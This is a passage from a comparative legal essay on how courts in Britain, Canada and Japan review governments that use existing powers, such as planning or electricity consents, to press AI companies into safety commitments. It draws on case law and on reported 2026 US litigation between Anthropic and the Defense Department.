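The reasons are less clear than the result. Lord Roskill accepted that the council could consider race relations when managing its parks, but thought the ban unreasonable and the pressure on the club unfair. Lord Templeman more directly called the ban a misuse of power, because the council was punishing a club that "had done nothing wrong". The council could try to persuade the club but, according to *Wheeler v Leicester City Council; In re Wheeler and others*, could not use "illegitimate pressure coupled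 with the threat of sanctions".

Even if AI safety is a relevant consideration under an Act, that does not necessarily mean officials may threaten to use that Act against a company until it signs an agreement. Training a frontier model and refusing to let outsiders test it are both lawful in Britain.

Officials use threats lawfully every day. A council can legitimately tell a taxi driver to repair his brakes or lose his licence, because the licence is meant to ensure that taxis are safe. In Wheeler, by contrast, the council wanted the club to take up a political position, which had very little to do with looking after a recreation ground. A government could reasonably say that it wants a company to control a real danger, not to express an opinion, but it would still have to connect that danger to the power it was using.

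### Lewisham and Shell

Lewisham, a London borough, wanted the Shell group to leave South Africa. In 1985 it decided to stop buying Shell products wherever it could get alternatives at a reasonable price, and it encouraged other councils to do the same. It used its ordinary power to choose its suppliers. Shell UK, the company it boycotted, did not trade in South Africa but belonged to the same group as a company that did.

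Lewisham defended the boycott under the same section 71, saying it would encourage good relations between racial groups in the borough. According to PastPaperHero's *R v Lewisham LBC, ex parte Shell UK Ltd*, Shell replied that the council's real motive was to influence the group's business in South Africa. Lord Justice Neill, giving the main judgment, thought a council could properly consider local race relations when deciding whom to trade with. If that had been Lewisham's only purpose, the boycott might have been lawful. But he found that Lewisham also wanted to pressure Shell to cut its links with South Africa. He could not separate this aim from the lawful one, and held that it invalidated the whole decision.

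This is the most useful of the three cases for AI, because the court accepted that the council had a proper purpose and still ruled against it. The pressure was also weak. Lewisham only stopped buying from Shell, which a private person could do for any reason, and took nothing that Shell had a right to keep. Refusing consent is much more serious, because the company cannot get that consent from anyone else.

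Parliament later dealt with boycotts expressly in the Local Government Act 1988, which required councils to ignore a supplier's business interests in particular countries when awarding contracts. A legislature can also expand officials' powers, by authorising them to require what they want.

A government that wanted to comply with these cases could ask for AI-safety commitments separately from its decision on a company's application. The company may sign for its own reasons, such as its reputation or its wish to sell to the government. But both sides would know about the pending application. If an official mentioned it while asking for the commitments, or if it stalled for no stated reason until the company signed, a judge might conclude that the request and the application had been linked from the start.

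### The Pergau dam

The councils in Wheeler and Lewisham were fairly open about what they wanted. In the Pergau Dam case of 1994, the minister gave a purpose that was clearly within the Act, but the court found that the evidence did not support it.

The Overseas Development and Co-operation Act 1980 allowed the Foreign Secretary to give aid "for the purpose of promoting the development" of another country, among other purposes. In 1991 Douglas Hurd approved support for a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia. It would cost the aid budget about £234 million, the largest sum ever provided for a single scheme under the budget's trade-related programme. Margaret Thatcher, as prime minister, had made the Malaysians an offer two years earlier, and Hurd thought withdrawing it would damage Britain's credibility and trade. Many people suspected a link to an arms deal, although the court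 did not base its decision on one.

Officials in the government's aid department had found that Malaysian consumers would pay more for electricity from the dam than from gas turbines. The department's senior civil servant, Sir Tim Lankester, advised against the project and would not authorise the spending until ministers formally instructed him to. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, and inquiries by parliamentary committees brought this to light. A campaign group, the World Development Movement, used this evidence to challenge the decision.

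Hurd said he had acted to promote development. Lord Justice Rose held that the court had to decide on the evidence whether the payment had a purpose within the Act, rather than simply accept the minister's word. The government's lawyers pointed out that the Act did not say "sound" development. Rose thought Parliament had hardly needed to say so, and that there was no economic argument for this dam.

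Some lawyers think the court came too close to judging aid policy for itself. The criticism has some merit, but the facts were extreme because the government's own experts had advised against the project in writing. A minister who refused a data centre "to protect the water supply" after her engineers had told her there was plenty of water would have the same problem. If the engineers were divided, a court would probably leave the judgment to her.

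Rose also said that if the dam had served a genuine development purpose, Hurd could properly have considered Britain's wider political and commercial interests in deciding whether to fund it. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the material influence test, since those interests clearly influenced Hurd. The best explanation is probably that a minister may weigh wider interests, such as Britain's reputation, when choosing among projects that already serve the Act's purpose. A government might try to justify considering AI safety on the same basis. Its case would be more convincing if the decision letter treated AI safety as one point among several than if the company could get its consent just by signing the commitments.

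### Proving what the minister wanted

Courts presume that officials acted lawfully, so the claimant has to prove the improper purpose. Officials rarely record such a purpose in writing, but the claimant may still be able to prove it by inference from the surrounding facts. In *Regina v Governor of Brixton Prison, ex parte Soblen* (1963), Lord Denning said that an act is unlawful if the minister does it "professedly for an authorised purpose, but in fact for a different purpose".

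The easiest evidence to get is what the government has published. If a policy document says that operators who accept AI testing will receive their consents sooner, the company needs little other evidence. Speeches are less reliable. Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee would help a company show what the government wanted in general, but not why another minister refused a particular building six months later.

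The Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning parliamentary proceedings, so a company could not accuse a minister in court of misleading MPs. It could probably still use the minister's words in Parliament to show why a decision was made. In 2007 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, allowed a landowner from St Vincent to rely on a speech by his prime minister in parliament as evidence that the government had taken his land for an improper purpose.

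Internal papers are usually better evidence, because officials write them before anyone has sued. In the 1980s, for example, Westminster City Council planned to sell more council homes in marginal wards and presented this as housing policy. Its papers helped an auditor show that leading councillors wanted to bring in people who were more likely to vote for them, and the House of Lords upheld his findings in 2001. A company might get such papers through freedom of information requests, a parliamentary inquiry or a leak.

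Once someone brings a claim, the government also has a duty of candour. It must give the court a full and fair account of how it reached its decision, including the parts that hurt its case. Sir John Donaldson, a senior judge, said in 1986 that the parties should conduct judicial review "with all the cards face upwards on the table", since the public authority starts with most of the cards. The government usually gives its account in witness statements, with the important documents attached. Claimants have no automatic right to search its files, as they might in an ordinary civil case, but a judge can order the government to produce particular documents.

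How well the duty works depends a good deal on whether government lawyers ask the right questions and officials have kept records. The court can draw conclusions from obvious gaps in an explanation. Judges are also wary of reasons that first appear after a claim has begun. If the refusal letter mentioned only AI safety and the witness statement is mainly about water, the company will ask when water became a reason for the refusal.

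National security concerns make the real purpose harder for the company to prove. A government worried about frontier models may well have intelligence that it does not want to publish. It can ask the judge to exclude a document, and if the judge agrees, neither side can rely on it. Alternatively, under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can ask for a closed hearing if disclosure would damage national security. The judge then sees the secret evidence, but the company and its lawyers do not. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer appointed by the government's chief law officer, argues on the company's behalf but generally cannot discuss the evidence with the company after seeing it.

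Closed evidence could justify a decision that looks weak on the open evidence, for instance by showing that a foreign intelligence service was involved in the investment. It could also include an email that proves the company's case. The special advocate could then rely on the email, but if the company won, it might never learn why.

Robert Soblen's case shows how government secrecy can make an improper purpose harder to prove. He had fled the United States after being convicted of spying, and Britain ordered his deportation there. He argued that this was a disguised extradition for an offence the extradition treaty did not cover. The government refused to disclose its correspondence with the Americans, and the Court of Appeal held that he had not proved his claim. Judges today examine claims of secrecy more closely. They still give ministers considerable room in assessing a threat, but much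 less in deciding whether the relevant Act allows them to act on it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two American courts have recently considered alleged pretext, a false reason that hides the real one, in a dispute about AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In late February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US law allows this designation so that the department can keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the department had relied on two statutes.

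On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the statute covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. It also found that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech.

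A British claimant would look for the same kinds of evidence. Hegseth announced the designation on social media, accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance", before his officials wrote the risk assessment, which they completed one business day later. Days before the announcement, he had threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which implied that they were essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the assessment emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, then dropped this and argued that it might tamper with a future version.

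The judge's approach to mixed motives also resembles the British one. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent it from performing some national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He held that the Secretary had acted within the statute and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised the designation at the hearing in May, while her two colleagues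 suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify it (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

Part of the disagreement is about how to read a statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. A British judge applying Padfield would consider those threats, although the wording of the Act would still come first.

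Neither ruling is final. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the other case. On 20 November the court had not yet decided whether to do so, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

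The rulings do not bind British courts and depend partly on American free-speech law. The facts are also nearly the opposite of those in the 300 MW example. The US government was penalising a company for insisting on limits to the use of its AI, whereas the government in the example wants a company to accept limits. The company could bring an improper-purpose challenge in either case, because such a challenge does not depend on whether the government's AI policy is cautious or reckless.

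## How Canadian courts test a power used for a new aim

Canada's best-known case on improper purpose, like the American dispute over Anthropic, concerned a government that punished someone it disagreed with. Frank Roncarelli ran a Montreal restaurant that had held a liquor licence for more than thirty years. Wikipedia's *Roncarelli v Duplessis* says that in the 1940s he provided bail for Jehovah's Witnesses arrested for distributing pamphlets attacking the Roman Catholic Church. Maurice Duplessis, Quebec's premier and attorney general, regarded the Witnesses as a threat to the Church. In December 1946 the head of Quebec's liquor commission cancelled the licence after Duplessis told him to.

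The liquor statute let the commission cancel a licence at its discretion and listed no grounds for doing so. Roncarelli sued Duplessis personally. In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (Supreme Court of Canada, 1959), six of the nine judges held that the premier had acted without legal authority and had to pay damages. Justice Ivan Rand wrote that in this kind of regulation there is "no such thing as absolute and untrammelled 'discretion'". *Witnessing Arbitrariness* opens with this passage. Rand reasoned that, unless an Act expressly says otherwise, officials cannot use its powers without regard to what the Act is for. Roncarelli had lawfully provided bail, which had no bearing on whether he was fit to serve drinks. *The Legacy of Roncarelli v. Duplessis* notes that lawyers still systematically invoke Rand's opinion against claims of unlimited discretion. The House of Lords reached much the same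 principle in Padfield nine years later.

The decision was also flawed because the legislature had given the power to the commission, and the premier had no role in cancelling licences. A premier who ordered an independent electricity regulator to delay a data centre's connection until its owner signed AI-safety commitments would invite both objections.

Roncarelli received about $33,000 plus costs. The Osgoode Society, which publishes Canadian legal history, calls his victory pyrrhic because the fight was ruinously expensive and his business never revived.

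Duplessis wanted to punish Roncarelli for something he had already done. A government in the 300 MW example would be trying to prevent a future danger, so its lawyers would argue that the Roncarelli decision has little relevance. The two Canadian cases closest to a repurposed power involved more respectable aims than Duplessis's.

### A shopping centre beside a highway

In Re Multi-Malls (1976), a developer needed a permit from Ontario's transport minister to give a planned shopping centre access to a provincial highway. The minister refused because the shopping centre conflicted with the government's land-use policy. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that he could not refuse for that reason. The highway statute gave him the permit power for purposes of roads and traffic, and land-use policy was extraneous to those purposes.

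The government's policy may have been sensible, and Ontario had planning laws through which it could pursue it. Roads and land use are also closely connected, since a shopping centre adds traffic to the road outside. If the minister had refused because the junction would be dangerous, he would have been using the power for its purpose. The promises in the 300 MW example are much less closely related to electricity or building law than shopping centres are to highways. Ontario's minister could also point to other statutes that served his aim, but Canada has no AI statute that serves the aim of these promises.

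Governments have more freedom when they withhold money. In *Hamilton-Wentworth (Regional Municipality) v. Ontario (Minister of Transportation)* (Ontario Divisional Court, 1991), which cited Multi-Malls, the court declined to review a new transport minister's decision because it was a policy choice about allocating public funds. Offering a subsidy to data centres whose owners accept outside testing would therefore be easier to defend in court than refusing permits to those whose owners do not. But courts do sometimes overturn spending decisions, as one did in a case against the city of Vancouver three years later.

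### Vancouver's boycott of Shell

In 1989 Vancouver's council resolved not to do business with Shell Canada until the international Shell group withdrew from South Africa. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada held by five to four, in *Shell Canada Products Limited v. City of Vancouver*, that the council had exceeded its powers. The facts were almost the same as in Lewisham, but the judges were much more closely divided.

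Justice John Sopinka wrote for the majority. A provincial statute, the Vancouver Charter, allowed Vancouver's council to provide for the good rule and government of the city. In Sopinka's view, even this general wording covered only municipal purposes. The council was trying to change how a company behaved on another continent, and he found no identifiable benefit to the city's residents. He also held that the resolutions discriminated against Shell in a way the Charter did not authorise.

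Justice Beverley McLachlin, who later became chief justice, wrote the dissent. She warned that judges who read a council's powers narrowly can easily replace the views of councillors, whom residents elect and can remove, with their own. In her view, the welfare of a city's people included their interest in expressing their identity as a community as well as their immediate material needs. A council could reasonably decide that its residents did not want their money going to a company whose conduct they found abhorrent. She also rejected the complaint of discrimination, because anyone with the power to choose a supplier must be free to prefer one to another.

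Her argument about purchasing is good. Vancouver was only declining to buy fuel, and it is hard to explain why a council should have to deal with a company that most of its voters want it to avoid. But the resolutions made the majority's conclusion easier to reach, because they said the boycott would last until Shell withdrew from South Africa. If the council had only wanted to avoid complicity, it would have cared less about what Shell did next.

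Courts have since increasingly accepted McLachlin's more generous approach to local powers. In *114957 Canada ltée (Spraytech, Société d'arrosage) et al. v. Hudson (Town)* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2001), the judges considered *Shell* but upheld a Quebec town's restrictions on garden pesticides. The town had relied on a general power to protect its residents' welfare, and the restrictions protected their health.

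A town council that wanted AI-safety commitments would try to rely on the pesticide case, and might argue that its residents are among the people a dangerous model could harm. They are, but they would be in no more danger than people a thousand miles away, and moving the data centre to the next town would not make them safer. A judge following the Shell majority would probably call this a national aim pursued with local powers. McLachlin's reasoning might not help the council either, since much of it concerned a city's freedom to choose its suppliers rather than its power to refuse permission.

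### Reasonableness review

These cases still show what counts as an improper purpose, but Canadian judges now approach such disputes through a general framework. It begins with the standard of review, which is how closely the court examines the decision. Under correctness review, the judge decides the right answer and imposes it, while reasonableness review asks whether the decision is justified given the legal and factual limits on the decision-maker.

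The Supreme Court of Canada made reasonableness the usual standard in 2019, in Vavilov. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living there under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the Citizenship Act makes an exception for the children of a foreign government's diplomats, representatives and employees. The official in charge of citizenship records decided that the exception covered Vavilov and cancelled his certificate.

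A Canadian court now presumes that reasonableness applies. It switches to correctness if the legislature has indicated that it wants a different standard, or if the rule of law requires a single right answer. The second exception covers constitutional questions, general questions of law that matter to the whole legal system, and disputes over the boundary between public bodies' authority. Whether a minister has stayed within her powers is not in itself an exception, although judges used to treat some such questions separately.

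The court then reads the decision and any reasons given for it. The challenger must show that the decision is unreasonable, either because the reasoning is incoherent or because the result cannot be justified on the facts and the law. The most important legal limit is usually the Act that confers the power. Officials may interpret that Act themselves, but their interpretation must fit its text, context and purpose.

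In theory, a Canadian minister has more room than a British one, because she may choose among reasonable readings of an Act when there is more than one, but the difference can be small in practice. In Vavilov, the judges deferred to the official in principle but still ruled against her, because she had not dealt with strong signs that Parliament meant the exception to citizenship by birth only for children of people with diplomatic immunity, which Vavilov's parents did not have.

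Suppose a Canadian minister refuses consent for the 300 MW data centre because the company will not let outsiders test its models. Her letter describes the dangers of frontier AI but never explains how the Act allows her to consider them. A court could set the refusal aside for that omission alone, even if it might have upheld the refusal had the letter explained this. Canadian courts give great weight to the reasons an official gave, so a government would need to work out its legal argument before using an old power for a new aim.

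### Regulations, from Katz to Auer

A government might prefer to make a general rule for all large data centres. Regulations and similar rules made under an Act are called subordinate legislation, and the federal and provincial cabinets make many of them. Until 2024, the courts protected these rules from legal challenge much more strongly than they protected individual decisions.

The leading authority was *Katz Group Canada Inc. v. Ontario (Health and Long-Term Care)* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2013). Ontario had spent decades trying to lower the price of generic drugs. In 2007 its health ministry found that some leading generics cost three times as much in Ontario as in Britain, France or Germany, and twenty-two times as much as in New Zealand. Manufacturers had been charging high prices and passing part of the money to pharmacies to win their business. The province banned these rebates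 in 2006, but manufacturers were soon paying pharmacies $800 million a year in "professional allowances" instead, which the province abolished in 2010.

At the same time, the cabinet also made regulations that effectively banned private-label drugs. Shoppers Drug Mart, a pharmacy chain, had set up a subsidiary to buy generics from their manufacturers and sell them under its own label. The cabinet imposed the ban under a power to set conditions that a drug must meet before the province would pay for it or allow pharmacists to substitute it for a brand-name drug. Shoppers and a rival argued that the ban would not reduce prices and so did not serve the statutes' purpose.

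Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for a unanimous court, said that they had misunderstood the court's task. The court had to decide only whether the ban was consistent with the aim of controlling drug costs. Whether the ban would work was a matter for the government. The ban was clearly connected to that aim, because a pharmacy that shared in a manufacturer's profits would want prices to stay high.

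Abella also stated a very demanding test. A regulation conflicted with its Act's purpose only if it was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to that purpose, and it would take an "egregious case" for a court to strike one down. She cited Shell as one of the authorities for this test, although the challenger had won that case.

After Vavilov, courts disagreed about whether the Katz test still applied. The Alberta Court of Appeal kept using it, while the Federal Court of Appeal switched to reasonableness review, as York University's *Auer v Auer* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court settled the matter in a case about child support. Roland Auer, a divorced father in Alberta, claimed that the federal guidelines made parents like him pay more than their share. The Divorce Act required the cabinet to base the guidelines on the principle that both spouses support their children according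 to their relative abilities to contribute. But the tables that set the basic payments did not account for the receiving parent's income.

In *Auer v. Auer* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2024), Auer lost his case, but the court accepted his argument about the test. Justice Suzanne Côté, writing for all nine judges, held that courts should normally review regulations for reasonableness. She found that the Katz threshold was so deferential that it did little to stop officials from stretching their powers, and that keeping a special test for regulations would complicate a framework meant to be simple. She also rejected the Alberta court's distinction between cabinet regulations and the rules made by tribunals or city councils, because a regulation gets its force from the Act, regardless of who made it.

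She kept the rest of Katz. A regulation must be consistent with both the specific provisions and the overall purpose of its Act, and judges read the two together broadly and purposively. They presume that the regulation is valid, so the challenger has to prove otherwise, and a court will prefer an interpretation that makes the regulation lawful. Judges still do not ask whether the policy is "necessary, wise, or effective in practice".

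The child-support guidelines easily passed the test because Parliament had given the cabinet extremely broad authority, which included choosing a formula. A court hearing an AI case would presumably also check whether the power granted was broad enough to include the cabinet's choice.

### The government's odds after Auer

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2024 rulings changed the law. The Canadian law firm Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg advises in *Coherence over deference* that they make regulations easier to challenge. BLG (2024), another Canadian firm, describes the new standard as only "slightly less onerous" for challengers. Sara Blake says in *Judicial review of a regulation* (2024) that the court confirmed the established scope of review, with deference to the regulator's interpretation of its statute. Paul Daly, a professor who helped argue Auer's case, writes in Administrative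 Law Matters' *Standard of Review of Regulations* (2024) that after the hearing he expected the court to adopt Vavilov but still uphold the guidelines.

The new test should matter most when a regulation has only a weak connection to its Act. Suppose an electricity statute lets the cabinet make regulations to keep the supply reliable. The cabinet requires every large data centre that trains frontier models to let outside experts test them for signs of deception, on the grounds that a deceptive model might one day attack the grid. Under Katz the government could have argued that the rule was not "completely unrelated" to a reliable supply, and it might well have won. After Auer it has the much harder task of showing that the statute can reasonably be read to cover the behaviour of software that a customer uses electricity to train. The government would do better with a narrower rule, such as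 a test of whether the model can break into the control systems of power stations.

Governments have still won the cases that matter most here. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in both Auer and its companion case, and in 2025 British Columbia's Court of Appeal sided with the government in Conifex, a dispute over electricity for cryptocurrency mining. The use of a clearly worded power remains very hard to challenge, but the government can no longer defend a poorly supported rule just by pointing to some link with the Act.

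The companion case, *TransAlta Generation Partnership v. Alberta* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2024), concerned rules that treat some companies worse than others. TransAlta owned coal-fired power stations in Alberta. In 2016 it agreed to end their coal emissions by the end of 2030, and the province promised it fourteen years of payments to compensate for losses from the plants' shorter lives. The next year a minister issued guidelines for valuing such property for local taxes. TransAlta argued that the guidelines discriminated against it by preventing it from claiming a lower valuation on the grounds that its plants would close early.

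Discrimination here means drawing distinctions between the people a rule covers, as Daly explains in *Discriminatory Regulations*, and has nothing to do with race or sex. At common law, officials need authority from the statute to draw such distinctions, although that authority can be implied. The judges found enough authority in Alberta's municipal legislation to uphold the guidelines. *Regulatory discrimination is authorized* (Blake, 2024) takes the result to mean that a regulation may treat companies differently for regulatory purposes.

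Any rule aimed at frontier AI would single out the data centres that train such models. TransAlta gives the government some support, because it shows that a statute can authorize a distinction without stating it expressly. But Alberta's minister was valuing property for tax, which was the job the Act had given him, and the closure date affected what the power stations were worth. A cabinet using an electricity Act to regulate AI models could not easily show a similar link between the distinction and the Act's purpose.

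### A rule for everyone or a decision about one company

Canadian courts now apply the reasonableness standard to both a cabinet regulation and a minister's decision about a single permit, but challenges to the two would differ.

A company refused a permit will usually have a letter explaining why. It can compare the letter with the Act and the evidence, and object if the minister ignored its main arguments. It can also argue that the minister treated it unfairly, for instance by relying on a report the company never saw. Those who make general rules normally owe no such duty of fairness to each person affected, and they seldom give formal reasons. The court has to reconstruct their reasoning from sources such as debates, policy statements and the impact analyses that accompany federal regulations. Côté accepted these sources, but warned judges to use them to see how a regulation relates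 to its Act, not to judge whether the policy is good.

Motive is also easier to use against an individual decision. If a minister refuses one company's permit in order to extract AI-safety commitments, Roncarelli and Multi-Malls apply directly. The law on regulations is less clear. Abella quoted with approval an Ontario ruling that the motives behind a regulation are irrelevant. Côté, however, repeated a remark from Vavilov that the record may reveal an improper motive, as it had in Roncarelli. She then added that the real issue is whether the regulation falls reasonably within the Act, but did not say how the two points fit together. A sensible reading is that a bad motive does not invalidate a regulation that the Act plainly allows, but evidence of what the cabinet wanted can help show that the regulation serves a purpose other than the Act's.

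Canadian courts have looked at such evidence before. In the 1970s Alberta's cabinet used an environmental power to restrict development in a belt about half a mile wide around Edmonton. A senior official then wrote to the landowners that the purpose was to establish a corridor for transport and utilities. One landowner challenged the restriction, and the Alberta Court of Appeal held it invalid.

A general regulation is probably safer for a government than a series of refusals, because it is presumed valid and is less likely to look like pressure on one company. But the government needs a power to make regulations on the subject, which a minister who only decides applications may not have. A cabinet also cannot cure the problem in Multi-Malls by imposing the same extraneous condition on everyone.

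### Federal and provincial limits

Britain's Parliament could remove almost any of these difficulties by passing a new Act. In Canada a new Act may be invalid, because the Constitution divides subjects between the federal Parliament and the provinces. A company could therefore argue first that the statute does not authorise a condition about AI, and second that the legislature had no authority to pass the statute if it does. Côté noted that courts review the second argument for correctness, which means the government's view of the Constitution must be right and not just reasonable.

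Judges decide such cases by looking at a law's purpose and effects to identify its "pith and substance", or what it is really about. Then they ask which level of government may legislate on that subject. This resembles the search for a power's purpose, and it creates similar trouble when a government uses a law about one thing to control another.

A province has broad authority over local land use, property and electricity generation, so it could fairly easily defend a rule about how much power a data centre draws. If the province instead tried to control how a company released its models across the country, the company would argue that the rule's real subject was outside provincial jurisdiction. The province might answer that it was regulating business activity within its borders, as provinces often do.

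Federal ministers, by contrast, have clear authority over matters such as national defence and foreign investment, which they review under the Investment Canada Act, but much less over an ordinary building on private land. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the main part of the federal Impact Assessment Act was unconstitutional. The Act let the federal government examine and potentially block large projects, including mines and power stations that provinces normally regulate. The majority objected that the government could base its decisions on effects outside federal jurisdiction.

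That ruling makes a federal approval an awkward way to obtain AI-safety commitments, even if Parliament amended the relevant Act to mention them. A law about the models themselves might have a better chance. In 2021 the court upheld national carbon pricing because it addressed a matter of genuine national concern that the provinces could not deal with alone. The federal government could make a similar argument about frontier AI, since a model trained in a province with weak rules could cause harm in all the others.

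## How Japanese courts test a power used for a new aim

Japanese judges start from a statute, whereas judges in Britain and Canada built their rules on improper purpose largely out of earlier cases. Under Article 30 of the Administrative Case Litigation Act of 1962, a court may annul a discretionary decision only if the agency exceeded or abused its discretion (Kadomatsu 2020, *Functions of the Proportionality Principle in Japanese Administrative Law*). The article does not define abuse. *Nuclear Power Plant Reactivation in Japan* (Tsuji 2019) lists violation of a statute's purpose among the factors that courts consider, along with unequal treatment, disproportionate measures and infringement of citizens' rights.

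Even this limited review goes further than some scholars once thought possible. The ordinary courts now hear claims against the government, but before the Second World War a single Administrative Court in Tokyo heard them. The leading scholar Tatsukichi Minobe argued that this court had no jurisdiction over fully discretionary acts.

### Purpose clauses and the limits of deference

Most Japanese statutes open with an article stating their purpose, so judges need much less of the inference that divided the House of Lords over rent caps in Spath Holme. But the article rarely settles a dispute, because it tends to end with a very broad aim, such as the development of the national economy, and a ministry can connect almost any policy to that. Judges therefore read the article together with the criteria for the particular power.

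In a case from 1981, a company wanted to import a self-defence spray called Strong Life, which contained a chemical controlled by the law on poisonous substances. The health minister refused to register the company as an importer because the spray could injure people. It could, and the law was meant to protect people's health, but the Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful because the law made registration depend on whether an importer had suitable equipment for handling the chemicals, not on what its products were for. A data-centre operator could make the same argument if an official had no complaint about its wiring or fire doors but refused approval because they objected to the model it was training.

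Courts defer much more when a statute asks for a broad political judgment. Tsuji describes the case of Alan McLean, an English teacher who entered Japan in 1969 on a one-year visa and joined protests against the Vietnam War. The justice ministry refused to extend his stay, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1978. According to *Supreme Court Precedents on the Review of Discretion*, a list published by Kagoshima University, the Supreme Court said that a court could intervene only if the decision had no basis in fact at all, or was plainly and seriously unreasonable by generally accepted social standards.

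The court also defers to technical expertise. When residents challenged the permit for the Ikata nuclear power station, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that judges should ask whether the experts had used unreasonable safety criteria or made mistakes in their examination too serious to overlook, rather than decide for themselves whether the reactor was safe. The residents lost, but the court helped future claimants by requiring the government to produce its criteria and evidence first. If the government fails to do so, judges presume its decision was unreasonable.

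The nuclear statute required the government to assess reactor safety. If a government worried about frontier models appointed a panel of AI experts to advise on permits under a statute that does not cover AI safety, judges would have no reason to defer to the panel in the same way.

### A cedar tree and a school hall

Japanese courts also examine how an official reached a decision, including which factors the official considered and how much weight each received. Scholars call this "review of the decision-making process". It overlaps with the British rules on relevant considerations but goes further, because British judges usually let the official decide how much weight to give a relevant factor.

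The method comes from a dispute over a plan to widen a highway in Nikko by taking land from the Toshogu shrine and felling a row of giant cedars, including one known as Taro. The construction minister approved the plan under the law on compulsory purchase, which required a project to make appropriate and rational use of land. In 1973 the Tokyo High Court ruled for the shrine. It accepted that the road was congested, but held that the minister had given far too little weight to the scenery and to the site's cultural and religious value, which nobody could restore. It also found that he had considered the traffic expected for the 1964 Olympics, which he should have ignored, and had exaggerated the risk that the old trees would blow down.

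The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2006. A teachers' union had asked to hold its annual research conference at a public junior high school in Kure. The head teacher at first agreed, but the city's board of education refused, saying that right-wing groups might protest and disturb the school and its neighbourhood. The court accepted that the board had discretion, since schools do not exist to host conferences. But it held the refusal unlawful because the conference was to take place on a weekend and the board had no concrete evidence that anyone planned to disrupt it. As Kadomatsu notes, the Supreme Court has made this kind of review part of its older test of generally accepted social standards, so a badly weighed decision can now fail a test that once ruled out only extreme results.

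*Refusal of a Park Permit for Lack of City Backing Held Unlawful* (Hitomi, 2019) discusses a case that looks more like a repurposed power. An association of small businesses in Matsubara, near Osaka, planned a festival in a city park for November 2014, with the proceeds going to earthquake recovery. The city's ordinance allowed the mayor to refuse a permit if the event would interfere with park management. The city refused because it had not officially backed the festival. The refusal was unlawful because a city's endorsement has little to do with whether an event will damage the park or get in other people's way.

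This kind of review could help either side in a dispute about AI. A company could use it to challenge a decision letter that discusses the dangers of frontier models at length but barely mentions the matters in the statute. But if the statute allows AI safety to be considered among other factors, an official who ignored good evidence of danger might also have weighed the factors badly.

### The playground beside the bathhouse

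The clearest Japanese ruling on improper purpose concerns a playground in a small town in Yamagata, in northern Japan. In 1968 a company planned to open a bathhouse there with private rooms where female staff would serve male customers. Such bathhouses were legal, although they were a thinly disguised part of the sex trade. Residents began campaigning against this one in May.

A national law on entertainment businesses prohibited bathhouses of this kind within 200 metres of certain places, including schools and officially authorised child-welfare facilities. It exempted bathhouses already in business when such a place opened nearby, so officials who wanted to use the rule had to act before the bathhouse opened. The town had a children's playground 134.5 metres from the site, but it had never been authorised as a welfare facility. The town consulted prefectural officials and the police, and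 applied for authorisation at their suggestion. The governor of Yamagata granted it in June, knowing the reason for the application. Fifty-one days later, the governor licensed the company to run a public bath.

The company opened in August anyway. After five employees had served about seventy customers, the authorities suspended its business in February 1969 and prosecuted it for operating too close to a child-welfare facility. Two courts found it guilty. The company also sued the prefecture for its losses.

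Both cases reached the same four judges of the Supreme Court in 1978. On 26 May the court ruled on the claim for damages in a judgment of barely a page. It held that the authorisation was a "marked abuse" of administrative power and upheld the award against the prefecture for the losses that the authorisation and the suspension had caused.

The Supreme Court (1978) gave fuller reasons in the criminal judgment three weeks later. Under the Child Welfare Act, a playground was meant to give children healthy play, improve their health and enrich their feelings. An application for authorisation, and the governor's decision on it, had to serve that purpose. The main motive here was to stop the bathhouse, and the judges found no indication in the record that the town had any other pressing need to upgrade the playground. They held that the authorisation was unlawful and had no effect against the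 company, and acquitted it.

The lower court had relied on the principle that the public welfare can justify limits on the freedom to do business, and many people in the town would have agreed that it justified them here. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could not use the law on playgrounds to block the bathhouse, but it did not say that those people were wrong to object to it.

The word "main" makes the ruling resemble the British dominant purpose test more than the stricter material influence test. The judges did not have to decide how they would rule if the town had genuinely needed an authorised playground. The town would probably have acted lawfully if it had been planning one for years and was merely pleased that it would also keep the bathhouse away. In the AI example, a city would be much closer to the Yamagata case if it hurriedly created a protected facility beside the 300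 MW site after the site's operator had refused to let outsiders test its models.

### Nineteen exhibits for Beijing

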